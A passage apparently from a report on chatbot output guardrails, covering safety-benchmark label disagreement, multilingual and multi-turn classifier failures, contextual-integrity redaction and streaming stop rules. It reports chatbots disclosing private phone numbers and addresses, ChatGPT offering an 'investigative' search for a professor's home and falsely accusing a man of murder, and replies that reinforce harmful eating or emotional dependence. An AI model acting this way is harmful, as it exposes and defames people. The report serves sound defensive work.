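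The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes. The developer was judging its own product against its own policy, so it had a reason to blame the labels. Still, some policy differences are easy to identify. HaloGuard's policy treats a rude response as safe if it doesn't help anyone cause harm, whereas a benchmark for toxic language might label it a violation.

Independent evidence also suggests that the labels are uncertain. Suleymanov and colleagues report that the human annotators of BeaverTails, another of the six benchmarks, agreed on only 81.68% of its safety labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used language models as annotators instead, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of a BeaverTails sample. It also estimates that a new group of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels.

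The human check by Mishra and colleagues gives a sense of what such disagreement does to F1. Two people labelled the same 1,050 responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103, and their reported rate of agreement implies that 93 responses were on both lists. If the first person's labels were the truth, the second person would have these scores:

- Precision: 93 ÷ 103 ≈ 0.90
- Recall: 93 ÷ 161 ≈ 0.58
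- F1: 2 × 0.90 × 0.58 ÷ (0.90 + 0.58) ≈ 0.70

A careful person would thus score lower than the best classifier, which reached 0.807 against a language model's labels. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because harmful responses made up a larger share of the human sample. Nor did the classifier necessarily judge harm better than a person, because it had trained on thousands of labels from the same language model that labelled its test.

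Some disagreement between datasets arises because their annotators answered different questions. Suleymanov and colleagues explain that BeaverTails labels are for the question and answer together, so a harmful prompt followed by a refusal can be labelled safe. The same exchange would be labelled unsafe in datasets whose labels are based on the prompt's intent. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tried to remove such differences by relabelling 32,460 samples from nine datasets under one list of 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled the difficult cases. This makes scores easier to compare, but an operator whose policy differs from that list would still need its own labels.

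Labelling a card number is much simpler than deciding whether a sympathetic reply encourages self-harm, which no formula can settle. Two people who see sixteen digits after the words "card number" will rarely disagree about what they are, and a checksum can expose a typing error.

Labels for personal data can be wrong, as OpenAI found when it corrected the PII-Masking-300k dataset. Most of the corrections added labels that were missing under an existing definition. Disputes over policy violations are more often about the definition itself, so rechecking the labels may not resolve them.

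### Differences between languages

Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 on PolyGuardPrompts, which contains the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. The differences in results between languages therefore can't come from subject matter.

| Language | False positive rate | Violations missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87.1 |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 82.7 |
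| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64.2 |

The average F1 across all 17 languages was 83.1, but the classifier did much worse in Hindi. If a chatbot produced the same number of violations in Hindi and English, the classifier would miss nearly five times as many in Hindi. It would also flag more of the acceptable replies in Hindi. As with the English model, the team generated some training examples from failures on this benchmark, so results on new conversations may be worse.

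Chatbots may violate policies more often in some languages than others, however. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, on prompts in ten languages designed to elicit harmful responses. They collected 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two of the configurations failed most often in English, although earlier research had led the researchers to expect the most failures in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, which together gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

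The study measured how well models refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't contradict the results for HaloGuard. The number of violations that reach users depends on both the model and the classifier. If a model produced half as many violations in Hindi as in English, a classifier with HaloGuard's miss rates would still let through more than twice as many in Hindi. An operator needs to test the model and the classifier together in every language its customers use.

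### Harm that builds over a conversation

Benchmarks for response classifiers mostly label one response at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over several responses. Suppose a customer talks to the grocer's chatbot every day about losing weight. On Monday it tells her that skipping breakfast is fine if she isn't hungry. On Tuesday it praises her for managing with a small lunch, and on Wednesday it agrees that soup is enough for supper. Each reply might be acceptable on its own, but together they encourage her to eat less and less.

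Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure formally. Let g(tᵢ) be the risk score that a classifier gives to turn i when it reads that turn alone, and let τ be the threshold for a flag. The conversation as a whole violates the policy, but every turn passes:

max g(tᵢ) < τ

If the three replies about food scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 and the threshold were 0.5, the classifier would flag none of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the last two but would also flag many harmless replies about diets. The definition also applies only if a score based on the earlier turns could have revealed the problem.

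One remedy is to give the classifier the whole conversation. The team tried this with 750 conversations in which people had gradually led a model towards harm and 222 harmless ones, all with three user turns. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a harmful conversation receives a higher score than a harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Qwen3Guard achieved 0.997 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 achieved 0.695, so having the whole conversation was not enough for every classifier to perform well. Qwen3Guard's result may overstate how well it detects harm, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections and could differ in style as well as in safety.

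Classifiers also do poorly on replies that are harmful only in context. *AERIC* (2026) tested several on DiaSafety, a collection of dialogues in which a reply's safety often depends on what came before it. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored an AUROC of 0.683, WildGuard 0.686 and Google's ShieldGemma 0.490. These figures come from a paper presenting a competing monitor, but that monitor itself reached only about 0.72.

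People often reveal distress gradually too. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write conversations about everyday tasks. Each contained five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One sign of depression was a passing apology for being slow after sleeping badly. The five signs appeared either together in the user's final message or spread over 21 turns. The researchers compared the model's last reply with the one the support workers expected.

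| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out. GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71% of those conversations, but usually less firmly than the workers wanted.

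Peart and colleagues tested the models without a response classifier, so the table doesn't give classifier error rates. It does show a difficulty that a classifier would share. A classifier that received only the last message and reply would have just one of the five signs and a helpful answer about dinner. The content policy would also have to list overlooking signs of distress as a violation, since the answer encourages nothing harmful.

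Another approach is to look for behaviour that may become harmful if it continues. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language, warns that individually benign replies can add up to a pattern that reinforces a user's beliefs. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues therefore built detectors for eight warning signs in a chatbot's replies, including claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake and presenting itself as better than human company. A single instance may be harmless, so the detectors record each one for later analysis without labelling the user as harmed.

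The Microsoft team ran its best detector on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations that earlier researchers collected to study delusions. After a reply with one of these signs, the next reply was about 4 to 7 times as likely as an average reply to contain the same sign. Some of this clustering would occur without escalation, because certain users and chatbots produce such replies throughout a conversation. The pattern still gives an operator information that judging each reply separately would not.

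A larger share of the detectors' flags were wrong on real conversations than on the team's own test. A simple classifier's precision fell from 76.3% on the test to an estimated 38.1% on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The precision of a two-stage version, in which a language model checked the simple classifier's flags, fell from 86.0% to an estimated 76.3%. The Replika estimates are rough because they are based on 100 flagged items. Akpinar and colleagues did not know what later happened to the users, so they could not say how many of the replies the detectors look for would be too many.

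## When is revealing personal data itself a policy violation?

When a grocer's chatbot gives a customer someone else's address, it leaks personal data. It also violates the content policy if that policy has a privacy rule, as many do. These rules seldom forbid all personal data, though, so whether a reply breaks one doesn't depend simply on how many names or phone numbers it contains.

### How policies word the privacy rule

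The MLCommons privacy category, as Abdelnasser and colleagues word it, depends on whether the person consented to the disclosure. Meta's version for Llama Guard is based instead on likely harm and covers sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, commits in general terms to safeguarding people's privacy. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the more specific rules in an earlier version. Sensitive personal data was "restricted content", which the model should not produce itself but could transform if the user supplied it. For example, if a customer pasted in a letter and asked for a translation, the model could include the sender's medical details in the translation, but it was not supposed to look up those details for the customer.

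A privacy classifier needs facts that the reply may not contain, such as whether the information was already public, whether its owner agreed to its disclosure, and who supplied it.

### Contextual integrity

In a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people share information in a particular setting, with expectations about where it will go next, and that a disclosure violates their privacy when it breaks those expectations. For example, a patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist but not with her employer.

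The theory describes each disclosure, or "flow", by five features:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the terms on which the subject or an earlier sender shared it, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

Suppose the grocer's chatbot writes "The number is 01632 960142" in four conversations. The sender is always the chatbot and the information always a phone number, but the other features differ.

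| Whose number it is | Who receives it | Terms on which the owner shared it | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grocer's helpline | A customer | The grocer published it for customers to call | Yes |
| The customer's own | The same customer | She gave it to the grocer for her deliveries | Yes |
| Her former partner's | The customer | He gave it to the grocer for his own deliveries | No |
| A councillor's office line | A customer who lives in the area | The council published it for residents to call | Yes |

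Only the former partner's number is a leak, but a redactor given only the reply would receive the same digits in all four cases, so it would mask all four numbers or none.

Changing one detail can change whether a disclosure is a violation. The chatbot could properly send the former partner's number to the driver delivering his shopping, because he shared it for that purpose. Giving out the customer's own number would be a leak if a stranger had broken into her account. The councillor's home number differs from her office number, even if a determined resident could find both.

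A response classifier can judge some of these cases if it has the rest of the conversation. Under the instructions in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the classifier judges only the assistant's last response but uses the earlier conversation as context. It could therefore detect that the customer had typed the number herself a minute earlier. But the conversation would not show what her former partner had agreed with the grocer, so the software would have to check his account.

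Contextual integrity also relies on settled expectations, and these change. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, recalls that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's phone number and address to every home. Many people would now object to a chatbot that gave out the same information. When people's expectations differ, an operator can use the theory to identify what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

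### RedactionBench

In *REDACTIONBENCH* (2026), Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues at A10 Networks, a networking and security company, tried to build this disagreement into a test. They annotated 200 documents, most based on real material, from 11 fields including medicine, law and finance. The median document contains 108 annotations, compared with medians of 3 to 7 in three widely used synthetic datasets.

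The annotations divide each document into three kinds of text. "Mandatory" items, such as access keys, are unsafe to share in any setting. "Contextual" items may need redacting, depending on facts outside the document. A redactor should leave the remaining text unchanged.

The team scores redactors with a measure called the R-Score:

R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for partly covered contextual items + penalties for masking harmless text)

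Suppose a letter contains four mandatory items and one contextual item. A redactor masks three of the mandatory items, half of the contextual item and one harmless word. Its score is:

3 ÷ (4 + 0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.55

It would have avoided the 0.5 penalty and scored 0.60 if it had either masked the whole contextual item or left it alone, because the measure accepts both choices. Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 model entries, and the best of each kind scored as follows.

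| System | Mean R-Score |
|---|---|
| Large general-purpose models with file-editing tools | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 0.58 |
| Redactors built on BERT, an older language model | 0.58 |
| GLiNER models | 0.47 |
| Small generative models trained for redaction or similar tasks | 0.45 |

These scores mostly measure how well a system finds clearly sensitive data and avoids masking harmless text. They barely measure its judgement in doubtful cases, because in most documents a redactor that masked every contextual item would score the same as one that masked none. The benchmark therefore tests contextual integrity less than its design suggests.

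The user study is more informative about the doubtful cases. Eighty-five people marked what they would redact in sections of about 25 lines, with the surrounding text visible. They redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones, and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone.

That last figure could mean that everyone masked about half of the items, or that half of the people masked them all. The team therefore measured how often two participants made different choices about the same item, which was 32.9% of the time for contextual items, 18.3% for mandatory items and 10.2% for harmless text. Some people redacted nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any. Because people are following different rules, an operator can't resolve this by averaging more people's choices and has to choose a rule and write it into the policy.

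On the 48 documents in the user study, the large models scored a mean of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the participants' majority choices. The participants lost points mainly by marking spans imprecisely and redacting more than they needed to, so the models' higher score doesn't mean that they understand privacy better than people do.

RedactionBench also tests redaction on documents rather than chatbot replies. It gives the redactor no user question, conversation history or system prompt, and it acknowledges that information harmless in one setting can be sensitive in another. Without that context, all four phone numbers in the grocer's example would look alike to the redactor.

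### Chatbots that gave out real phone numbers

In May 2026, MIT Technology Review published journalist Eileen Guo's investigation into chatbots that disclosed people's contact details. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a translation in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, describes two kinds of disclosure: correct details that the owner did not expect strangers to see, and real numbers attached to the wrong person or business.

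In an example of the first, Meira Gilbert asked Google's Gemini for the contact information of her colleague Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Gemini summarised Eiger's research and then gave her private phone number. Guo later made the same request and also got the number, after an initial refusal.

Eiger had put the number online herself the year before, for a technology workshop. It appeared far down in ordinary Google results, and Gilbert said she would never have found it there. Gemini arguably did not break a rule that covers only non-public information. But it did violate contextual integrity, because Eiger had shared the number with people interested in a workshop and Gemini gave it to anyone who asked.

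The students then asked ChatGPT about a professor. It first said that the information was unavailable, but offered to try a "more investigative" approach if they suggested a neighbourhood or a possible co-owner's name for his house. When they did, it used city property records to find the professor's home address, the price he paid for the house and his spouse's name. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Guo that she couldn't comment without a screenshot and the name of the model. Eiger, Gilbert and a third student, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, are continuing the research, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

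A stranger messaged Daniel Abraham, an Israeli software engineer, on WhatsApp for help with an account at PayBox, a payment app, because Gemini had given Abraham's number as the company's support line. Abraham has never worked at PayBox, and the company doesn't offer support on WhatsApp. Gemini may have gotten his number from a question-and-answer site where it appeared in 2015.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a similar case, which became public in November 2026. It summarises a report in the Spanish newspaper El País about an engineer called Fernando. Between August and October, he received at least eight calls and messages meant for pharmacies, shops and other businesses. Gemini Flash had given out his number in most of the cases he could trace, and ChatGPT had done so in one. Google suggested that Gemini might have invented the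 number, while an AI researcher thought it might once have appeared on business pages.

Even a check based on contextual integrity can miss such errors. A pharmacy's helpline number is appropriate to give a customer, and nothing in the reply shows that the number is Fernando's. Only a comparison with the pharmacy's real number would expose the mistake. The mistake can also cause a second leak. One person who contacted Fernando sent him her name, her photograph and details of a health treatment.

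Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, compared five products by asking each for his own phone number.

| Chatbot | His phone number | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gave a former number | It also gave a former address and a different Matt Novak's number. |
| Gemini | Refused | It suggested e-mail addresses that he had made public. |
| Perplexity | Refused | It gave his username on Signal, a messaging app. |
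| Grok | Refused | It recognised that he was asking about himself. |
| Claude | Refused | It still refused when he claimed to have been given the number before. |

ChatGPT seems to have found the old number in a public-records request that Novak sent to a US government agency in 2016. Gemini did well in this test, but it had given Gilbert and Guo a private number. According to Guo, the technology site Futurism found in 2025 that Grok often supplied phone numbers and addresses. Yet Grok refused Novak despite repeated pleas. These are too few requests to rank the products, but the results suggest that one refusal is poor evidence of how a chatbot will respond to the next request.

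The chatbots also had different instructions. Guo reports that Anthropic tells Claude to prefer answers with the least personal, private or confidential information about other people. This instruction favours refusal even when the information is technically public.

A model may refuse to give an address and still help someone find it. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, published an exchange in which Gemini declined to provide a home address. When the user asked where else to look, Gemini listed people-search websites, noting what each offers and which are free. The list revealed no one's personal data, so a redactor would have nothing to mask, and the list would probably fall outside the MLCommons privacy category. An operator that wanted to stop such help would need a separate rule against helping users locate private individuals.

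### Traits that the chatbot infers

A reply can also reveal something private that nobody wrote down. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gave language models Reddit posts and asked them to infer the writers' location, income, sex and other traits. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model guesses the city.

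*AgentDoxx* reports that later systems have gone beyond guessing traits and identified some people from anonymised interviews, so removing the obvious clues only partly protects people.

Suppose two flatmates share a grocery account, and one asks the grocer's chatbot why the other has changed her usual order. The chatbot replies that she is probably pregnant, because she has stopped buying wine and started buying folic acid. The flatmate who asked knows who "she" is, but a redactor would let the reply through unchanged because it contains no name, number or address.

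By the standards of contextual integrity, this is a clear violation. The flatmate gave the grocer her shopping list so that it could deliver her shopping, not so that it could draw conclusions about her health and pass them on. A policy that forbids "revealing" information is less clear, because the chatbot offered a guess, and the guess could be wrong. The grocer could remove the doubt with a more specific rule:

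*The reply is a violation if it draws a conclusion about another person's health, religion, sexuality or politics that the person has not stated.*

A classifier given a written policy could apply this rule without finding a specific span of text. It would need both the customer's question and the reply. The grocer would have to test it on examples to check that it allows general remarks about who buys folic acid.

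Whether revealing personal data is a violation also depends on who receives it. The Star's opinion column *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026) explains how readers can find out what Gemini and ChatGPT have inferred about them. Giving those answers only to the person they describe is not a leak, though the answers may be unsettling.

### A false accusation against a named person

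When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison. It also falsely said that he had tried to murder a third son (Fortune, 2025).

On 20 March 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. It argues that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb also argues that a small warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is not enough.

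noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, twenty months after it was filed. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as the lead authority, and the latest entry in noyb's record of the case is an update from the Commission on 30 June 2025.

A redactor would easily have found Holmen's name in the reply. Masking it would have left a sentence saying that {NAME} had murdered his two sons. But the question had named Holmen, so anyone who asked it would still have known whom the accusation was about.

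The reply fits the MLCommons category for defamation better than the one for privacy. Abdelnasser and colleagues define defamation as a response that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. A classifier can recognise an accusation of murder but usually can't tell from the text whether it is true. The same words could be an accurate summary of the news if they described a man convicted of murder.

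An operator could fact-check every accusation of a serious crime that the chatbot makes against a named person, or forbid such accusations. The grocer could safely forbid them because its customers have no reason to ask about murders, but a news service's readers expect to learn about real trials, so it could not.

### Should a redactor mask everything?

An operator could avoid most of these judgements by masking all the personal data it finds. This rule is easy to state and audit, and nobody has to decide whose data it is. The RedactionBench user study gives some support for this approach, because people differed so much in their judgements that it would be hard to turn them into consistent labels for a classifier.

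How many useful replies redaction spoils depends on how often personal data belongs in a reply. Suppose that 1,000 of the grocer's replies contain a phone number. In 940 it is the grocer's helpline, in 50 it is the customer's own number, and in 10 it belongs to someone else who has not agreed to share it. A redactor that found and masked every phone number would prevent 10 leaks but spoil 990 useful replies, or 99 for each leak prevented.

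The grocer can do much better with two lists, one of its own published numbers and one of the details in the logged-in customer's account. If the redactor masks only numbers that are on neither list, it prevents the same 10 leaks and spoils none of the 990 replies. This also catches the kind of mistake that affected Abraham and Fernando, since a stranger's number would not be on either list, even if the chatbot presented it as the helpline. The method fails if an account contains the wrong details or if someone else has logged in to it.

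A general assistant such as ChatGPT can't rely on such short lists. Its users ask for the numbers of restaurants, surgeries, embassies and politicians all over the world, and many of those numbers look like private ones. Masking them all would make the assistant much less useful. But if it were allowed to repeat anything already on the web, it could have disclosed Eiger's number and Novak's old address. A sensible compromise is to show a number only if the organisation's own website gives it as a contact, though the assistant would have to check the source before replying.

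When the check can't determine whether revealing personal data would be a violation, masking the data is usually safer. A customer can look up a restaurant's number if it is masked by mistake, but revealing someone's home address to a stranger can't be undone. Crisis lines and emergency numbers are an exception because someone in danger may not look elsewhere for a masked number, so an operator should add those to the list of permitted numbers first.

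## What can be done once a check has fired?

A check only produces a finding, such as a score above a threshold or a span of text that looks like a phone number. The application has to act on it. The main options are to stop the response, replace the rest of it, or let it finish and send it for review. Lenin and colleagues, for instance, leave this choice to the application when HaloGuard 2.0 flags a response.

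| Action | What it suits | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Personal data in a clear span | The masked details, which may be what she asked for |
| Block | A response that is harmful as a whole | The entire reply, including any harmless parts |
| Stop mid-stream | A violation that begins partway through a streamed reply | The rest of the reply, though she may already have read some of the harm |
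| Rewrite | A violation that a small change would remove | Time, and perhaps some accuracy |
| Send to a person | A doubtful case that can wait | Time, and some privacy |
| Offer help | Signs that the user is in danger | The original reply |
| Only record | Testing a new check, or watching for patterns | Protection, because the reply arrives unchanged |

### Masking and blocking

Masking suits personal data because it usually takes up only a short span and the rest of the reply is still useful without it. If the grocer's chatbot writes "Peter Marsh has your order, but our driver will bring you another by six", a redactor can mask the name and the customer still learns everything she needs.

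A violation rarely has such a span. Suppose the redactor hid the key words in the reply that encourages the customer to starve herself, leaving "you may as well go on {REMOVED}". She would still know what it meant, because she had just said she had hardly eaten since Sunday. Dangerous instructions have the same problem, because a reader can often fill a gap from the surrounding steps.

Guardrails AI, an open-source framework for checking model output, has a "fix" action that can remove a swear word without making the remark less hostile. In one example, it turns "damn you!" into "you!". The same action works well on personal data. In another example, it replaces a man's name and e-mail address with placeholders, and the sentence is still readable.

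Amazon Bedrock's settings reflect this difference. Operators can block, mask or just detect content, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, but masking is available only with the sensitive-information filters, so they can't mask hate speech or a denied topic. They can block or mask personal data in both prompts and responses, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025).

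Blocking sometimes suits personal data too. AWS gives the example of a chatbot that answers general questions from public documents. Its replies have little reason to contain private details, so any that appear suggest a fault elsewhere, and the rest of the reply may be unreliable. Software may also have to block text it can't edit. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway that connects applications to language models, says that when a policy would mask something in an attached document, it blocks the request instead.

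Masking works badly when the personal data is the answer. If a customer asks how to complain about a delivery, the reply "Call {PHONE} or e-mail {EMAIL} and ask for {NAME}" is useless to her. An application could measure how much of the reply the placeholders cover and, above some limit, replace the reply with a short message about where to find the details. It could also mask only part of the data. Databricks suggests hiding all but the last four digits of a card number, which would let a customer recognise her card without displaying the full number.

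### Rewriting a faulty reply

Rewriting can remove some violations that masking can't. Databricks lets operators write custom guardrails that "sanitise" text. The operator tells the evaluating model how to change any text it flags, for instance by deleting the offending sentence, and the model returns a complete revised version. Databricks' ready-made template for unsafe content can only block text.

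Deleting only the offending part of a reply would suit the grocer's rule against recommending rivals. If a reply said that rye bread was out of stock, suggested another shop and promised more bread on Friday, the guardrail could delete the suggestion and keep the rest. Deletion wouldn't work for a reply that encouraged self-harm in every paragraph, because nothing worth sending would remain.

The model that wrote the reply can also correct it. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, present a family of Polish language models with a program called Guard that sits between the user and the model. When the user doesn't need the reply to stream, Guard works as follows:

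1. It waits for the complete reply and runs its filters, which include trained classifiers and lists of banned expressions.
2. If the reply fails, Guard can send the model a "repair prompt" that asks it to revise or remove the offending passage.
3. Guard runs the filters again on the revised reply.
4. It delivers the revision if it passes.

Operators can have Guard return a fixed text instead. Repairing an answer seems most useful when a small change would make it acceptable. For example, if the grocer's chatbot told a customer with coeliac disease that some biscuits were safe for her, the model could change this to say that they are labelled gluten-free.

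Kocoń and colleagues tested Guard on 1,600 items, and it was correct on 94% of both ordinary and adversarial prompts. The results don't separate repaired replies from blocked ones, so they don't show how often a repair succeeds. Guard also checks the revised reply with the same filters as the original, so if the model rewords harmful content in a way the filters miss, Guard will deliver it.

Repair takes longer than masking because the model has to write again. Guardrails AI can first correct the text automatically and check the result, then ask the model for a new answer only if the corrected text fails. A phone number that shouldn't be in the answer would rarely require the second step.

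### Recording and human review

An operator can also let the reply through and record the finding. Bedrock's detect mode does this so that operators can test a filter before it affects customers. In AWS's example, a violence filter at its highest strength would block text even when its confidence was low. Detect mode shows this without blocking anything, so the operator can reduce the strength and test again. Databricks has a similar log mode. Recording also suits warning signs that matter mainly when they accumulate, such as a chatbot repeatedly claiming to have emotions.

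These records can expose personal data. When Bedrock masks a phone number, the trace it returns to the application still contains the original, because AWS says the application may need it. Operators who log responses on Databricks also keep the raw text of responses that the guardrail blocked. An employee with access to the logs could therefore read an address that the customer never saw.

Recording what a check finds protects people only if someone acts on it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's system flagged hundreds of messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation. An operator that turns on detect mode should therefore decide in advance who will read the findings and when the trial run will end.

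Having a person review every flag is rarely practical. With HaloGuard's error rates on WildGuardTest and a 1% rate of violations, 100,000 responses would produce 5,550 flags. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 92.5 hours, including about 81 hours on false alarms. If the chatbot wrote that many responses every day, the operator would need about 12 full-time reviewers.

Human review works better for a small number of doubtful cases. A customer who wants to know where her shopping is won't wait an hour for a reviewer, so the application usually has to deliver or withhold the reply before the review. The operator can still use the review to correct the policy or to contact someone who received bad advice. The customer also loses some privacy, since a stranger reads her conversation.

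### Why a redactor has to wait

Streaming makes all of this harder because the user starts reading before the model has finished writing. The words that identify a phone number may come after the digits, as in "01632 960142 is Peter's mobile", and Privacy Filter misses more phone numbers in that order. The application therefore has to hold back some text until the redactor has processed enough of what follows.

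AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways Bedrock can check a streamed response. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock holds back one or more chunks, checks them and then sends them. This delays the text, but the user receives nothing unchecked. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each chunk as soon as it is available and checks it in the background. If it finds a violation, it blocks the chunks that follow.

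Masking works only in synchronous mode. AWS doesn't say why, but the obvious reason is that a placeholder can't replace a phone number the user has already read. Blocking the later chunks doesn't help much either, because the first chunk may have contained the whole number. Asynchronous mode is less risky for a violation that develops over several paragraphs, since stopping the response partway still prevents some of the harm.

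Other systems make the same trade-off with different defaults. The software described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* checks 200 tokens at a time by default and carries over 50 tokens between chunks. The overlap should help a redactor recognise an address that falls across a boundary. But also by default, the user receives each chunk before the check runs, and 200 tokens can easily contain several addresses.

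LiteLLM's default is more cautious. It withholds the entire response until the check is complete, then delivers it all at once. This gives the redactor the whole reply as context, but the user loses the benefit of streaming. If users don't want to wait, the operator can keep streaming the text and run the check only as an audit, which records leaks without preventing them.

### When should a classifier stop a stream?

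A response classifier that checks a stream must decide before the reply is complete. The aim is to stop at the onset, which Lenin and colleagues define as the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe. If a reply apologises, adds a warning and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure begins.

The training examples for HaloGuard 2.0 marked where harm began, with tokens before that point labelled "safe" and those from it onwards labelled "unsafe". When a reply changed from safe to unsafe partway through, mistakes within 16 tokens of the change counted three to five times as much as other mistakes, depending on the stage of training. This pushed the classifier to learn where the harm began as well as whether there was any.

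A classifier can often judge a response from its opening, but the opening can also mislead. The first few words of a chemistry answer might lead to a refusal, a textbook explanation or a usable recipe. If the classifier waits until it is certain, the user can read the recipe, but stopping the response too soon risks interrupting a legitimate answer.

HaloGuard 2.0 gives each token a score pₜ, its estimate of the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It stops at the first token t that meets either of two conditions:

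pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

Suppose a reply starts with four harmless tokens and then encourages the customer to skip meals. The scores here are invented.

| Token | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.78 | Continue, because only one score has reached 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.22 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.35 | Continue |
| 5 (onset) | 0.64 | Continue |
| 6 | 0.81 | Continue, because the score before it was below 0.70 |
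| 7 | 0.90 | Stop, because two scores in a row have reached 0.70 |

A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped this reply at token 2, before it contained anything harmful. The two-token condition, which Lenin and colleagues took from Qwen3Guard's streaming classifier, ignores such isolated peaks. The 0.975 condition is for very short replies. If a customer asks whether she can stop taking her heart tablets, the harmful answer may be the single word "Yes", which a rule that always required two tokens could never catch. The multilingual version of HaloGuard has this weakness because it requires three tokens in a row at 0.675 or above.

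Once the rule fires, the verdict is final, even if later scores fall. By then, the customer could already have seen tokens 5, 6 and 7. If the application always held back the latest three tokens, she would have seen none of them. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer like this for operators who can't tolerate any exposure to the most serious harms. The buffer would have to be longer if the classifier took longer to recognise the violation, and no buffer helps if the rule never fires.

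*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) uses a different rule, which ends the response once the number of tokens judged harmful reaches a preset limit. If every score of 0.70 or more counted as harmful and the limit were three, this rule would also stop the example at token 7, but its count would include the stray peak at token 2. In a long, harmless reply, enough stray peaks could reach the limit and cause a false alarm.

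Another approach is to check whole sentences. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging individual tokens produces unstable decisions and frequent false positives, because a fragment of a sentence has too little meaning. Its classifier checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next one, and releases only text that passes. The user waits slightly longer but never sees part of a sentence that is then blocked. SentGuard competes with the token-level methods it criticizes, and HaloGuard's two-token condition is meant to reduce the same instability.

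PLLuM's Guard also checks a stream sentence by sentence. At the first violation, it ends the stream and sends a refusal. It can't use its repair step because the user may already have received the earlier sentences, and rewriting them would require the application to remove text from the user's screen.

Token-by-token checking sounds expensive, but at the 0.37 milliseconds per token that Lenin and colleagues report for 64 simultaneous responses, a reply of 500 tokens would use only about 0.19 seconds of a graphics processor's time. The figure is a share of the work, though, and no single user gets a verdict that quickly. Each step takes 23.7 milliseconds and scores one token from every response:

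23.7 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.37

The classifier scores one token while the chatbot writes the next, so it causes a delay only when it is slower than the chatbot. A chatbot that produced a token every 25 milliseconds could run at full speed, but one that produced a token every 10 milliseconds would have to wait or show some text unchecked.

### When the user is in a crisis

Stopping a stream can do harm when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the customer tells the grocer's chatbot that she wants to die. The chatbot's reply has three sentences, which say that it is sorry she feels this way, that thoughts of suicide can pass, and that she can call a helpline at any hour. If the classifier mistook the second sentence for a violation, Guard's streaming rule would send her a refusal instead of the sentence about the helpline.

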